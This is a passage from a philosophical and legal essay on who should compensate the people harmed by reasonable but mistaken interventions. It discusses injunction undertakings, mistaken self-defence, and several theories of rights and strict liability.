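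At this stage the judge does not decide who is right. Lord Diplock set out the English approach in *American Cyanamid v Ethicon* (1975), in a passage that the legal research company Alexi quotes. Unless the material shows no real prospect of success at trial, the judge then considers the "balance of convenience", which roughly means comparing the harm of wrongly stopping the work with the harm of wrongly letting it continue.

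Before getting the order, the householder normally has to give a cross-undertaking in damages. The law firm Harneys' *Cross-undertaking in damages principles* (2022) defines this as a binding promise to the court to compensate the other side for any loss if the injunction is later discharged. An English practice direction calls for such a promise with any injunction, according to a commentary on the legal database i-law. The promise usually leaves the judge some discretion. In a dispute over frozen assets before the Singapore High Court (2022), the applicants had promised to pay any compensation ordered if the court found that the freeze had caused loss and decided that the defendants should be compensated.

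At trial, new soil tests show that the wall was never in danger. The developer's crew and crane have stood idle for four months, at a cost of $60,000. The judge lifts the injunction and can order an inquiry into how much of that loss the injunction caused.

The householder will probably have to pay, but the developer has no automatic right to the money. The English Court of Appeal explained why in *Cheltenham and Gloucester Building Society v Ricketts*.

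In *Cheltenham and Gloucester Building Society v Ricketts* (1993), the judges treated the undertaking as a promise to the court, not to the other party. A court is likely to enforce it if the injunction should never have been granted, but may decide not to.

Canadian courts have differed over when an applicant must compensate a defendant for an injunction. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Undertaking as to damages in context of dismissal for delay* describes some decisions that awarded compensation whenever the claim failed, and others that required the applicant to have obtained the injunction wrongly or lost on the merits. The distinction matters because an applicant can lose for reasons unrelated to whether the danger was real.

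In American federal courts, Rule 65(c) generally requires the applicant to provide security, often a bond, in an amount the judge considers proper. That amount usually also limits what the other side can recover. If the judge had set it at $40,000, the developer would normally be unable to recover the remaining $20,000 of its loss.

This procedure does not imply that the householder was at fault. The householder had an expert's report and told the court the truth, and a judge agreed that the work should stop. This is perhaps the closest practical equivalent to Keeton's conditional fault, since the householder may interfere only by agreeing to pay. But unlike the householder, the captain and the wolf hunters made no promise.

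Lord Diplock gave one reason for the practice, which was that it helped judges avoid expressing a view on the merits before they had heard the case. Norton Rose Fulbright gives another: injunctions can do considerable economic harm, so applicants should have to think about what a mistake would cost them. If the wall fell, the householder would lose $500,000. Write *p* for the probability that the digging would bring it down, and ignore legal fees. A householder who must pay for a false alarm gains on average from an injunction only if:

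*p* × $500,000 > (1 − *p*) × $60,000

This holds when *p* is above about 11%. Without the undertaking, the householder would gain from stopping the work on almost any suspicion, because the developer would bear the whole cost of a false alarm.

Public authorities are often exempt. In December 2010 the Financial Services Authority, then a British regulator, obtained an order freezing some defendants' assets. The order, which the UK Supreme Court later quoted, stated that the regulator offered no cross-undertaking in damages. Rule 65(c) likewise exempts the United States government from giving security.

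### Should a mistaken defender pay?

Simons asks whether defenders who make a reasonable mistake should compensate their innocent victims, and also discusses people who justifiably injure a bystander to save themselves. In a passage quoted in Steinhoff's *Replies* (2018), Simons finds it "indefensible" on first impression that the law might protect people less against serious injury than against damage to their property. But Simons thinks American judges would be right to hesitate before ordering full payment for the injury, because the sums could be enormous and might deter people from doing what they reasonably believed necessary to save themselves.

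Simons then imagines a future in which doctors can cure any such injury promptly and cheaply. In that world, people who justifiably injured someone would have to make sure that the victim got the cure. This suggests that the difficulty is the cost of compensation. So Steinhoff concludes that someone may have a moral duty to compensate even if a court should cap the payment, or should not enforce it against someone it would ruin financially.

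These arguments concern necessity, but they apply fairly well to mistakes. A mooring post costs $500 and a damaged spine may cost millions, which is a good reason to limit awards or insure against them, but not to award nothing. The worry about deterrence also seems weak for self-defence, since people who think they are about to die are unlikely to think about a lawsuit.

The American tort scholar Richard Wright argues that a reasonably mistaken defender is excused, not justified, and should pay for the actual harm. On this view, the captain in the dock case acted wrongly in shooting the dockhand, because the dockhand threatened nobody. The captain's evidence is a good reason not to blame or punish the captain, but it does not explain why the dockhand should bear the loss.

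*The Role of Reasonableness in Self-Defence* defends the opposite view, that a person has a right to respond to what reasonably appears to be an attack, and argues that treating the mistake as an excuse leads to counter-intuitive results when people defend third parties. This argument has some appeal. A passer-by who calmly drags an apparent attacker off a stranger has not been overwhelmed by fear and seems to have done just what we would want, so calling the act merely "excused" sounds grudging.

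But choosing between these views does not settle who pays. The crew in *Vincent* were justified, and the shipowner still had to pay for the damage to the dock. Someone could likewise accept that the captain was justified in shooting and still think the captain owes the dockhand compensation. So Wright's conclusion about payment can be correct even if the argument about excuse is wrong.

### What explains the pattern?

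The main rules are as follows. Each row assumes that the intervener acted in good faith and on reasonable evidence.

| Mistake | Who usually bears the loss | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Entering land or taking goods in the belief that they are one's own | Intervener | Damages for land are often nominal |
| Killing a dog taken for a wolf | Intervener | Good faith is no defence |
| Sheltering on another's land from an apparent danger (US) | Intervener | The entry itself is lawful |
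| Private arrest when nobody had committed the crime (England and many US states) | Intervener | Police, and often shopkeepers, have more protection |
| Interim injunction that proves unwarranted | Intervener | English courts have discretion; a US bond usually caps the payment |
| Self-defence against an apparent attacker | Harmed party | *Ashley* left open a stricter English rule |
| Defence of somebody else (US) | Harmed party, under the Restatement | Older decisions often made the rescuer pay |
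| Reporting a suspected breach of EU law | Harmed party | The directive covers only certain fields |
| Reporting suspected child abuse (US) | Harmed party | Details vary by state |

The kind of interest at stake does not explain this. If anything, the rules protect belongings more than bodies, since the owner of a dog gets $50 and a wounded officer may get nothing. But they do not consistently favour property either, because a person whom a private citizen wrongly arrests can recover for the loss of liberty.

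The time available to check looks more promising. A householder can commission a second survey before going to court, while Courvoisier had to decide in seconds. John Fleming, who wrote a leading textbook on torts, thought that the urgent need to act could justify excusing a reasonable mistake in defence of another person. Forbes objects that this would excuse almost everybody, because people who use force in defence are nearly always in a hurry. Besides, urgency already helps to show that the interveners in the table all made reasonable mistakes, and it is not clear why it should count again in deciding who pays.

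Economists have a related account that explains the property cases better. Visscher (2008), in *Justifications and Excuses in the Economic Analysis of Tort Law*, imagines a neighbour who values Visscher's car at €10,000 when Visscher values it at €8,000. The neighbour should buy the car rather than steal it, because asking is easy and theft leads both sides to waste money on locks and on breaking them. When bargaining is too difficult, the law may instead let people take what they need and pay its value. That fits the captain at the stranger's dock, who could not stop to negotiate. But it makes the self-defence rule harder to explain. Courvoisier could not bargain with Raymond either, so by this reasoning he should have been free to act but required to pay.

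The wish to encourage an act explains the reporting rules much better. Suppose a teacher thinks there is a 30% chance that a pupil is being abused, and that a false alarm would cost the family $20,000. If the teacher had to pay for false alarms, reporting would cost them an average of 0.7 × $20,000, or $14,000. The teacher would get nothing in return, because the benefit of a correct report goes to the child. Few teachers would report on those terms, and it would be perverse to prosecute them for not reporting while also making them pay for honest mistakes. The householder also risks having to pay for a mistake, but may save a wall by acting.

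Private arrest also fits this explanation, but less neatly. A citizen who catches a thief benefits other people too, but the state may prefer to leave this to the police. Rescuers are a harder case. Forbes doubts that liability rules much affect whether bystanders help, and suggests that making them pay might usefully discourage mistaken rescues. Teachers and doctors seem more likely to know the rule and respond to it, because they have training and perhaps an employer's lawyer to ask.

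Still, the need to protect reporters shows only that the teacher should not pay, not that the family should bear the loss, since somebody else could compensate them. It also hardly applies to self-defence, because people need no encouragement from the courts to protect their own lives. The dockhand therefore has at least as good a case for payment as the owner of the mooring post, and suffered a much more serious loss.

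## Does a reasonable mistake wrong the person it harms?

Suppose the mistaken resident only knocks the twin unconscious, and she wakes up with a large hospital bill. Her family, a charity or the state might help her pay it, but on most accounts, whether she has a claim on the resident in particular depends on whether the resident acted against one of her rights. Kaplan (2018), in *In Defense of Compensation*, describes the legal version of this view, in which people have primary rights, such as the right not to be hit, and a person who infringes one gives the victim a secondary right to compensation.

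If the resident infringed no right, the twin seems to be in the position of someone hit by a falling branch. Other people may have a duty to help her, but nobody has a duty to repair what they did to her. (Not everyone ties the duty of repair to an infringed right. Keeton's conditional fault can produce a debt without one, and Spafford denies that a blameless infringement produces a debt.) So before asking about payment, we need to know whether the resident wronged her, that is, failed to give her something the resident owed to her in particular.

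### Rights that follow the facts

People normally have a right not to be attacked, but they can lose it by unjustly threatening someone. Philosophers call a person who has lost this right "liable" to defensive force. The twin threatened nobody, so if rights depend on the facts, she kept her right and the resident acted against it.

Jonathan Quong defends this verdict in *The Morality of Defensive Force*, which Lars Christie (2022, not the Christie who wrote about *Vincent*) examines in *Mortal Mistakes*. On Quong's view, force used on liable people does not wrong them, they may not fight back, outsiders may join in against them, and nobody owes them compensation afterwards. He thinks the resident is liable because the resident's evidence justified the attack only by suggesting that the twin had lost a right, which she had not. Quong argues that someone who acts on such evidence goes out on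 a "moral limb", and that if the evidence is misleading, it is fairer for that person to bear the harm than for the innocent person under attack to bear it.

This reasoning does not cover every justified but mistaken interference. A neighbour who breaks down a door because of a smell of gas thinks the danger matters more than the door, not that the householder has lost any rights. Lars Christie exploits this gap with a case in which Albert, who hates Betty, diverts a runaway trolley to kill her. He ignores evidence that this will save five people, who in fact were never in danger. That evidence gave no reason to think Betty lacked rights, so Quong's principle does not make Albert liable, although he is plainly a murderer.

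The case is a problem for Quong's account of what others may do to Albert, but it doesn't cast doubt on Betty's right. Both philosophers accept that preventing a much greater harm can justify infringing a right that someone still has. The householder likewise keeps the right not to have their door broken, whether or not there is any gas.

### Rights that follow the evidence

Michael Zimmerman would deny that the resident wronged the twin. His argument in *Living with Uncertainty* (2008) starts with what people ought to do and then turns to their rights. It relies on a kind of case that Frank Jackson made famous. Littlejohn's critical notice of the book adds numbers to the case. A doctor has three drugs. Drug B will partially cure the patient, which is worth 40. Of drugs A and C, one will cure the patient completely, worth 50, and the other will kill the patient, worth −100. The doctor cannot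 find out which is which.

A random choice between A and C has an average value of 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × (−100), or −25. A conscientious doctor will therefore give drug B. But the doctor knows that B is not the best drug, because one of A and C would cure the patient completely. If obligations depended on the facts, the doctor would knowingly do wrong by giving B, and Zimmerman thinks conscientious people don't do that. He concludes that we ought to do whatever is most reasonable given our evidence, which he calls the Prospective View.

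Zimmerman then adds that you have a right against me that I not do something exactly when I have an obligation to you not to do it. Given the evidence, the resident had no obligation to hold back, so the twin had no right that the resident do so. Zimmerman thinks we have no right that others not harm us, only a right that they not impose risks of harm on us. The evidence of the person who acts determines what counts as a risk.

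Zimmerman had used similar reasoning in *Risk, Rights, and Restitution* (2006) when discussing a case in which Thomson turns on her stove and accidentally causes her neighbour's death. Thomson held that she was permitted to turn on the stove but ought not to have caused the death. Zimmerman replies that these claims cannot both be true, and he rejects the second.

The twin can still defend herself on this approach, as van der Vossen (2016) argues in *Uncertain Rights Against Defense*. The resident has good evidence that the twin is about to attack, so she is liable to the resident's force. But she knows that she is innocent, so the resident is also liable to her force. A passer-by who recognises her may help her too. She has almost everything that Quong would give her during the fight, but much less afterwards, because the resident breached no duty to her and so has nothing to repair.

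Van der Vossen finds it unfair to put the whole burden on the resident, because the resident was not at fault and contributed no more to the disaster than the twin did by knocking. He is right about fault, but his claim about their contributions is hard to accept. Asking for help at a door endangers nobody, whereas the resident chose to use serious force and could have known that even good evidence is sometimes wrong.

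Littlejohn uses an example to test whether harming someone innocently creates a special duty. Mustard cooks dinner for a new neighbour, Plum, using wild mushrooms that he has good reason to think are safe. They are poisonous, and Plum becomes violently ill. Another neighbour, White, is just as ill from food poisoning that Mustard didn't cause. Mustard has enough medicine for only one of them. Littlejohn thinks Mustard has a stronger duty to help Plum. If his only duty were to help people in need, Plum's claim would be no stronger than White's.

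Zimmerman objects that such special duties leave equally needy people like White "out in the cold", and that the person who caused the harm may be as innocent as the victim. Littlejohn answers that White would be just as needy if Mustard had poisoned Plum on purpose, and nobody thinks White's need would then cancel Plum's special claim. As for innocence, we often have demanding duties to help people whose troubles we did nothing to cause. These are good replies. Zimmerman could still say that Mustard's duty comes from having caused the illness, not from a right of Plum's, but he would then be conceding that Mustard owes her something special.

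The Prospective View also makes rights surprisingly easy to lose. Zimmerman's later book, *Ignorance and Moral Obligation* (2014), counts only the justified beliefs a person actually holds. A review points out that if you borrow a book, promise to return it and then completely forget, the owner may no longer have a right to get it back. Zimmerman also accepts that an innocent defendant has no right to an acquittal if the prosecution, in good faith, makes a compelling case, though he adds that the defendant does not deserve the punishment.

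Bruno extends this argument to slaves in the ancient Hittite kingdom. If their owners could not have recognised that slavery was wrong, the slaves had no right to freedom, and a liberation movement would have been trying to create that right rather than to get people to respect it. One could avoid this result by saying that only ignorance of ordinary facts affects our rights, not ignorance of morality, but that would not help in the cases of the forgotten book and the twin, where the ignorance is factual.

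### Bruno's trilemma

Bruno agrees with Zimmerman that what we ought to do depends on our evidence, but wants to keep rights that follow the facts. To show why this is difficult, he imagines that Sam wants to read his flatmate Rayan's diary. Rayan has never agreed to this. One day her identical twin, whom Sam has never heard of, pretends to be Rayan and tells him to go ahead. Three plausible claims then cause trouble:

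1. If Rayan has not consented to Sam reading her diary, she has a right against him that he not read it.
2. If Rayan has a right against Sam that he not do something, he has an obligation to her not to do it.
3. If Sam has an obligation not to do something, he ought not to do it.

Rayan has not consented, so together these imply that Sam ought not to read the diary. But if what Sam ought to do depends on his evidence, a fact can count against reading it only if he has some access to that fact. He has no access to the fact that Rayan has not consented, and we can assume that nothing else counts against reading it. So it is false that he ought not to read it. Anyone who ties "ought" to evidence must therefore give up one of the three claims. The same argument works for the twin if we replace Rayan's right with a right not to be attacked unless you have forfeited your protection.

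Zimmerman gives up the claim about Rayan's right. Bruno thinks the link between rights and obligations is part of what a right is, so he looks instead at the link between obligations and what we ought to do. This second link already seems too strong, because obligations can conflict, as when Sam needed the diary to find an injured woman's blood group. A natural repair is to say that an obligation always gives us *a reason* to comply, which a stronger reason can outweigh.

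That repair works for the emergency case but not for the deception case. On the evidence-based view, reasons must also be accessible, and Sam, having been deceived, has no accessible reason to leave the diary closed. Other reasons therefore have nothing to outweigh, so Bruno has to reject even this weaker link.

Other philosophers, called "specificationists", hold that rights contain exceptions. Rayan's right, fully stated, is that nobody read her diary without her consent unless a life depends on it or another exception applies. Adding an exception for reasonable mistakes would remove the trilemma, because the resident would then have infringed no right of the twin's, just as Feinberg's hiker would infringe no right of the cabin's owner.

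Bruno objects that the list of exceptions would be so long that nobody could know what rights they have. Russ Shafer-Landau suggests that a few general exceptions might be enough, such as one for preventing significant harm. But that exception would need a standard for how much harm is significant. If the amount is fixed, preventing that much harm would justify any invasion of privacy, however serious, and preventing slightly less would not justify even a glance at a diary. If the amount varies with the importance of the privacy at stake, we are weighing rights again, which the exceptions were supposed to make unnecessary.

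Specificationists also have trouble explaining why the hiker owes the cabin's owner anything. John Oberdiek suggests that the hiker does because he had to sacrifice something valuable. Bruno replies that people who give all their spare money to one good charity also sacrifice something valuable, but don't owe the other charities an explanation or payment. A specificationist could write the payment into the right, so that people may break in only if there is an emergency and they pay. This would resemble Keeton's conditional fault, and a similar clause could get the twin her money. But a hiker who left full payment on the table would then have respected all the owner's rights, and Bruno thinks there would still be something to explain.

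His own solution is that an obligation can hold without giving the person who has it any reason to comply. The resident had an obligation not to attack the twin and infringed her right by attacking, but had no way of knowing the facts behind that obligation. Bruno suggests that inability might work in a similar way. If somebody enters your house under an irresistible post-hypnotic suggestion, it makes some sense to say that they infringed your property right, even though they could not have stayed out.

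Bruno answers the objection that an obligation like this is useless by arguing that the right behind it still entitles people to demand that others comply. If Rayan sees Sam on a security camera opening the drawer and tells him over an intercom to stop, Sam now has evidence that something is wrong and should check before reading on. This entitlement helps Rayan more than it helps the twin. Sam can put the diary down and phone his flatmate, but the resident thinks there are only seconds to act, and the killer would also deny being the killer.

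The right is more useful to the twin afterwards. Once the resident learns the truth, Bruno's account supports a duty to explain what happened and, plausibly, to compensate the twin. Until then, the resident has no such duty, because duties to make amends also depend on evidence. But the twin may still demand an explanation and compensation, and her demand can give the resident the missing evidence.

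Bruno admits that obligations without reasons are a large departure from how most people think about rights. Distinguishing the reasons that exist from the reasons a person has can soften this departure. There was a very strong reason not to attack the twin, but the resident did not have it. Bruno thinks this only partly helps, since the reasons we have still settle what we ought to do. Even so, the distinction describes the case more naturally and leaves the twin with the same claims.

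### Who created the appearance?

Neither the resident nor Sam was reacting to anything threatening that the harmed party had done. In *The Moral Grounds of Reasonably Mistaken Self-Defense* (2020), Jorgensen Bolinger argues that this matters to whether that person was wronged. In one case, Alex follows Dahlia home at night to scare her, then rushes at her in an alley, and she tasers him. In another, an extremely reliable source wrongly tells a dignitary that Alishan is an assassin, and the dignitary tasers Alishan when he comes over to shake hands. Most people think the dignitary wronged Alishan but Dahlia did not wrong Alex. The strength of the evidence can't explain the difference, since the dignitary's evidence was excellent.

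Jorgensen Bolinger assumes that rights protect people against actual harm, and explains the difference by the fair distribution of risk. People who live close together and fear attack can mistakenly fail to defend themselves against a real attacker, or mistakenly hurt someone harmless. If everyone decides alone how to balance these two risks, people who are quick to use force make themselves safer by endangering others. Cautious people face more danger, and groups that others wrongly find suspicious suffer most from mistaken defence.

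Members of the community therefore have a duty to cooperate in sharing the risk more fairly. They can do so through a social norm that treats certain behaviour, such as aiming a weapon at someone, as a signal of attack. Someone who gives such a signal when they could easily have avoided it cannot reasonably ask others to take the extra risk of waiting to see what happens. If the defender's mistake is reasonable, the person who gave the signal has no complaint and no claim to compensation.

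The norm protects defenders only if they have made a reasonable effort to get better evidence, have no evidence that undermines the signal, and use no more force than a real attack would justify. The community must also know that the behaviour counts as a signal, and its members must normally be able to avoid the behaviour without undue burden.

Two cases show that whether a reasonable mistake wrongs the person it harms depends heavily on how easily that person could have avoided causing alarm. Aston, hurrying to his car at night, follows a lone woman through a parking garage. He means no harm, but he could easily have slowed down or taken another route, so she does not wrong him by using a taser. Avon, a black man, runs out of the rain into a lobby with a cash machine and reaches for his wallet. A woman inside tasers him, partly because she knows the local crime statistics. Avon could have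 avoided alarming her only by staying away from cash machines, which nobody can fairly ask of him, so she wrongs him. An earlier paper, *Reasonable Mistakes and Regulative Norms* (2017), concluded that if no norm based on evidence can be freed from racial bias, the only just alternative is one that permits no mistakes.

The twin did not signal aggression, because she cannot change her face and was knocking on the door to ask for help. So the resident wronged her, however good the evidence was, and she keeps her complaint and her claim to repair. The same is true of the dockhand, who was only carrying a drill for work. Forbes's exception for victims who induced the mistake needed a test of responsibility, and avoidability also provides that test.

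The account is harder to accept when somebody gives a signal under duress. Suppose a villain threatens to kill a man's family unless he points an unloaded gun at a stranger, and the stranger shoots him. Under the account, the man has no complaint against the stranger, because pointing a gun is normally easy to avoid. Jorgensen Bolinger defends this result by arguing that defenders can respond only to what they can see. That is a good reason to let the stranger shoot, but a weaker reason to refuse the man compensation once everyone knows about the threat.

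In *Mistaken Defense and the Unbundling of Rights*, Clark (2025) distinguishes losing a right from losing the "perks" that usually come with it, such as standing to complain or to claim compensation. Someone who bluffs with an unloaded gun might keep the right but lose the standing to complain. Conversely, the coerced man might lose his right not to be shot but keep a claim to his medical costs, perhaps against the villain first. If claims can outlast rights, the resident may still owe the twin something even if Zimmerman is correct that the twin had no right against the blow.

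## Does someone who harms without blame owe compensation?

Suppose the twin's hospital bill is $40,000, and that the resident infringed her right but is not to blame. Many philosophers would say that the resident must pay at least part of the bill. They accept the compensation thesis, the claim that whoever infringes a right thereby acquires a special duty to compensate for the resulting loss. The duty is special because it falls only on the infringer.

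Making the resident pay compensation can seem unfair, because the resident did everything morality required. There was some chance that the person at the door was innocent. That chance counted against striking, but striking was still permissible on the evidence. If the resident must also pay when the person turns out to be innocent, the same risk seems to count twice.

### What the cabin case proves

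Bazargan answers this complaint with a version of the cabin case. A walker in a remote area suffers a sudden injury and is losing blood. Nobody is home at the only cabin nearby, so the walker breaks in, uses the owner's bandages and calls for help. The argument then runs:

1. If doing everything that one's evidence requires ruled out liability, the walker would owe the owner nothing.
2. The walker does owe the owner for the window and the bandages.
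3. Therefore, doing everything that one's evidence requires does not rule out liability.

The argument is valid, and the first premise is hard to dispute because the walker plainly met every requirement. People are more likely to dispute the second. Bazargan sets the case in a country where the state barely functions, to avoid the objection that the state should pay. Either the walker or the owner must therefore bear the cost. Bazargan admits that charging the walker may be unfair, but thinks that charging the owner would be more unfair.

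Sugarman, who thinks owners should help without charging, would still reject the second premise. Another of Bazargan's examples is harder to dispute. An attacker throws a spear at you, and you can survive only by using a bystander's arm as a shield. The bystander gets shallow cuts and the attacker escapes. It seems right that you should pay for the stitches, even if cabin owners ought to give their bandages away. The example also shows that the debt does not depend on property damage.

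So the second premise is fairly secure. But the argument shows only that blameless people can owe compensation, not that the resident does. Bazargan acknowledges this, claiming to have answered some objections to a moral version of strict liability but not to have fully defended it. We still need a positive reason to think that the resident owes compensation.

### Gambling with someone else's safety

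Bazargan's reason is that the resident took a moral gamble. Striking might save the resident's life, but it might also injure an innocent person. The resident chose that risk and the twin did not, so it is fair for the resident to bear some of the loss.

A person can cause harm without taking a gamble of this kind. *Killing Minimally Responsible Threats* (Bazargan 2014) contrasts the resident with a woman who kills somebody by answering her phone, which has been secretly wired to a bomb. She had no more reason to expect this than anyone else with a phone, so she bears no responsibility for the death. The resident bears some, because anyone can see that using serious force on a person carries a real risk of wronging them. In the payment case the risk was 10%, because the evidence left that much chance that the invoice was genuine.

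Kimberly Ferzan, a philosopher of criminal law, thinks the gambling argument applies too widely. In a passage from *Culpable Aggression* (2012) that Bazargan quotes, she argues that people who do not defend themselves are also gambling, with their own lives. Since the resident is not morally required to take that gamble, she thinks the resident should not be liable for declining it. Bazargan replies that risking your own life differs from risking someone else's. By striking, the resident moved a danger from themselves to another person, who turned out to be innocent.

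Ferzan's point is a good reason to let the resident strike, but a much weaker reason to excuse the resident from paying the hospital bill, because paying it next month does not require anyone to stand still in front of a killer. Ferzan was also mainly concerned with defensive force, and held that people become liable to it only if they are culpable. Bazargan reads this as leaving room for blameless people to owe money.

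Steel, in *Defensive and Remedial Liability*, argues that liability to defensive force and liability to pay compensation have much the same basis. Imagine that somebody is about to inject you with a poison that has a 75% chance of killing you, and you can stop them only by breaking their arm. Now imagine that they have already injected you, and you can reach the antidote only by breaking their arm. The reasons that permit you to break their arm seem much the same in both cases. Compensation often works like the antidote, because it pays for treatment that stops an injury from getting worse. So if the twin may use some force to prevent the blameless resident's blow, she should also be able to claim the cost of treating the injury. This will not persuade someone who thinks that she may not fight back, but few people think that.

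The gamble argument leaves open how much the resident owes. For defensive force, Bazargan proposes that a person is liable to no more than their share of responsibility for the harm. If the same rule applied to compensation, a resident who was 10% responsible would owe at most $4,000 of the $40,000, and the twin would have to cover the rest. Yet the walker, who is no more to blame than the resident, is supposed to pay for the whole window. Bazargan does not apply the rule to compensation, so there is no contradiction, but a defender of the gamble argument has to choose between full payment and payment in proportion to responsibility.

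Another case is a careful driver who hits black ice and injures a pedestrian. Driving risks other people's safety, but Bazargan concedes that English and American tort law would not make this driver compensate the pedestrian. The proposed explanation is that driving benefits almost everyone, including people on foot, so careful drivers should not have to bear its costs. By contrast, if a rocket at a private firework display veers off despite every precaution and hits a passer-by in the eye, Bazargan thinks it far from obvious that the passer-by could not sue. The law is similarly strict with people who transport explosives or keep venomous snakes.

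This explanation may also apply to some interveners. A street where people act on a smell of gas is safer for every householder, including the one whose door gets broken for nothing. If shared benefits excuse the driver, they should partly excuse the neighbour too. They excuse the resident less, since it is doubtful that living near someone who shoots suspected killers on sight makes people safer. Even in the neighbour's case, the benefit to the whole street is no reason to leave one householder with the entire cost of the door.

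Steel suggests that paying for accidents makes them less bad for the victims, so people at risk can more reasonably accept an activity like the firework display. Keeton's conditional fault lacked a reason for permission to depend on payment, and this argument partly supplies one. It fits planned activities, such as firework displays, better than emergencies, in which people may act even if they cannot pay.

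### How far the cabin case reaches

The walker knew that an innocent person would lose something, and the walker benefited. These two facts might explain the debt. Mistaken interveners often lack the knowledge, the benefit, or both.

| Intervener | Did the evidence show that an innocent person would lose? | Whom was the act meant to protect? | Did it protect them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker who breaks into a cabin | Yes | The walker | Yes |
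| Neighbour who smells gas | Yes | People in or near the house | No |
| Manufacturer whose AI agent holds a payment | A 10% chance | The manufacturer | No |
| Mistaken resident | A small chance | The resident | No |

If compensation were owed only for a benefit, the other three would owe nothing, and neither would the captain whose storm never came. But benefit cannot fully explain the walker's debt. Suppose the walker is unhurt and breaks into the cabin to bandage a stranger, who dies anyway. The owner has lost just as much, and it would be odd if the stranger's death cancelled the owner's claim.

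If the walker owes money because the walker knowingly took someone else's property, then the neighbour owes the householder for the door for the same reason. The resident, by contrast, thought that the person at the door had lost any right to complain, so it is harder to extend the argument from necessity to mistake in the resident's case than in the neighbour's.

The gamble argument can support that further step, but it applies less well to people who act for others. Bazargan describes the driver and the resident as gambling with other people's lives for their own benefit, whereas the neighbour was trying to protect others, perhaps including the householder. Bazargan's definition of responsibility is wider than this description. It covers people who risk violating others' rights in pursuit of their "practical commitments", which could include a commitment to saving strangers. But the argument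 from fairness still loses some of its force, because it is easier to explain why the resident may not shift a personal danger onto the twin without paying than why someone who faced no such danger should have to pay.

The neighbour still made a choice in which the householder had no say, and that is enough to give the householder some claim. *Responsibility and compensation rights* proposes a sensible limit. On its view, people who are responsible for wrongly infringing a right, for instance because they do it knowingly, must pay for all the resulting harm. People who could not have known that they were acting wrongly, or who were not acting wrongly at all, pay only for the harm they are responsible for, which might exclude anything they could not have foreseen. If so, a neighbour who breaks a $900 door and unforeseeably crushes a $50,000 violin leaning against the other side would owe $900.

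The same test is harder to apply to the resident, who could foresee that a hard blow would put somebody in hospital but had little reason to expect that person to be innocent. The resident owes $40,000 if the test requires only that an injury was foreseeable, but perhaps nothing if it requires that an injury to an innocent person was foreseeable.

### Spafford's trilemma

Spafford thinks that cases like the resident's show the compensation thesis to be false. They make trouble for three claims that each look plausible:

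1. The resident wronged the twin.
2. Whoever wrongs someone has a special duty to compensate them.
3. Making a blameless person pay is so unfair that no acceptable theory of rights can require it.

The first two claims imply that the resident must compensate the twin, and the third rules this out. Zimmerman would avoid the contradiction by denying that the resident wronged the twin. Spafford holds that the resident did wrong her, because she neither consented to the blow nor did anything to forfeit her right against it.

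Thomson would avoid this argument by limiting the second claim. She accepts the compensation thesis in general but, as Spafford notes, her 1990 book *The Realm of Rights* makes an exception for blameless infringements. The exception can't cover all of them, because Thomson insists that the person who takes the steak from your freezer must pay, and that person is not to blame either. Presumably it covers only people who do not realise that they are infringing a right. The neighbour would then owe money for the door, but the resident would owe nothing for the twin's injuries. This result is close to the law's pattern and no easier to justify. Spafford objects that Thomson gives no principled reason for the exception, and offers the argument against the thesis to supply one.

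Jorgensen Bolinger rejects the third claim. She agrees that charging a blameless person is troubling, but points out that somebody has to bear the loss. Charging the victim seems worse, because the loss came from the other person's choice. It is worse still if some people are especially likely to suffer from other people's reasonable mistakes. If five careful people each mistake the same man for a burglar, requiring each of them to compensate him divides the losses among five people. Otherwise, he bears them all. She also compares a reasonable mistake to a rational bet that loses, since the bettor still has to pay.

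Spafford replies that this is a false dilemma, because the resident and the twin could pay $20,000 each. If two careful people had each injured her, all three could pay a third of the total. Nobody is to blame, so Spafford thinks it would be arbitrary to charge only one of them.

The proposal comes from luck egalitarianism, the view that it is unjust for some people to be worse off than others unless this reflects a choice whose consequences they can fairly be left to bear. Spafford illustrates it with three people left in lasting pain by coyote bites. The first was a baby on a doorstep. The second decided to wrestle the coyote for fun. The third went running in a safe part of a city and met a coyote that had just escaped from the zoo. Each has a neighbour who is otherwise equally well off. It seems that the neighbours of the baby and the runner should share the burden of the injury, but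 the wrestler's neighbour should not.

Spafford argues that people should bear a special share of a cost only if they are to blame for creating it. Luck egalitarians often say that people should bear the costs of their own choices, which might seem to support making the resident pay. The runner is meant as a counterexample, someone who freely made a choice that led to a cost but could not have foreseen it and is not to blame. The resident is not to blame either, so Spafford's view implies that the resident and the twin should split the bill.

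But the runner hurt nobody else. The runner's blamelessness is a good reason for a neighbour to help after such bad luck, but it does not follow that blamelessness would protect the runner from having to pay for an injury to another person. Spafford says that treating the two situations differently would be arbitrary without some principled explanation. One obvious candidate is that the twin had a right not to be hit by the resident, while nobody had a right that the runner stay at home. Spafford might object that this assumes the compensation thesis. It may, but the assumption is not arbitrary, because that right is already part of the first claim in the trilemma.

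It is also not arbitrary to charge the resident more than the twin, because only the resident chose what happened, and choice can matter even when no one is to blame. Splitting the bill equally would ignore this difference.

Luck egalitarianism also gives a surprising answer about Feinberg's hiker. Spafford counts a choice as creating a cost only if another available choice would have left people better off overall, and the hiker had no better choice than breaking in. If the hiker and the owner were equally well off beforehand and the window cost $300, it seems that each should pay $150. (If we treat the hiker's survival as a gain for them to share, the owner should receive more than $300.) Most people think the hiker owes $300. Anyone who follows Spafford here must therefore also give up the premise about the cabin that Bazargan's argument depends on, which is a serious drawback.

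Finally, Spafford's cases contain only two people. In a town of 1,000 equally well-off people, everyone would owe $40 under the same theory, so the resident would owe no more than the baker. That might be best if the town could collect the money. If it can't, the twin still needs someone to pay. Steel imagines someone who culpably puts you at risk of drowning. A lifeguard could save you by organising bystanders into a human chain but chooses not to, so you can save yourself only by harming the person who endangered you. Steel thinks you may do so, even though a fairer arrangement was possible. The resident is not culpable, but in both cases the fairer arrangement does little for the victim because nobody has made it.

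### Other arguments for the compensation thesis

Spafford also answers several independent arguments for making the infringer pay. The philosopher Loren Lomasky, for example, thinks the hiker should pay because the break-in served only the hiker's projects. Spafford replies that an infringement may benefit someone other than the person who commits it, and by Lomasky's reasoning the beneficiary should then pay. The reply is right, and after a false alarm there may be no beneficiary.

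Another argument is that the resident infringed the twin's right, while nobody infringed the runner's, and this ought to make some difference. It seems to make none if both get half their costs from somebody else. Spafford answers that the resident owes the twin an apology, which nobody owes the runner. The apology does mark the difference, but it may not be enough. If you accidentally break a friend's laptop, then apologize and give them half the price of a new one, your friend still has to pay the other half for something you did.

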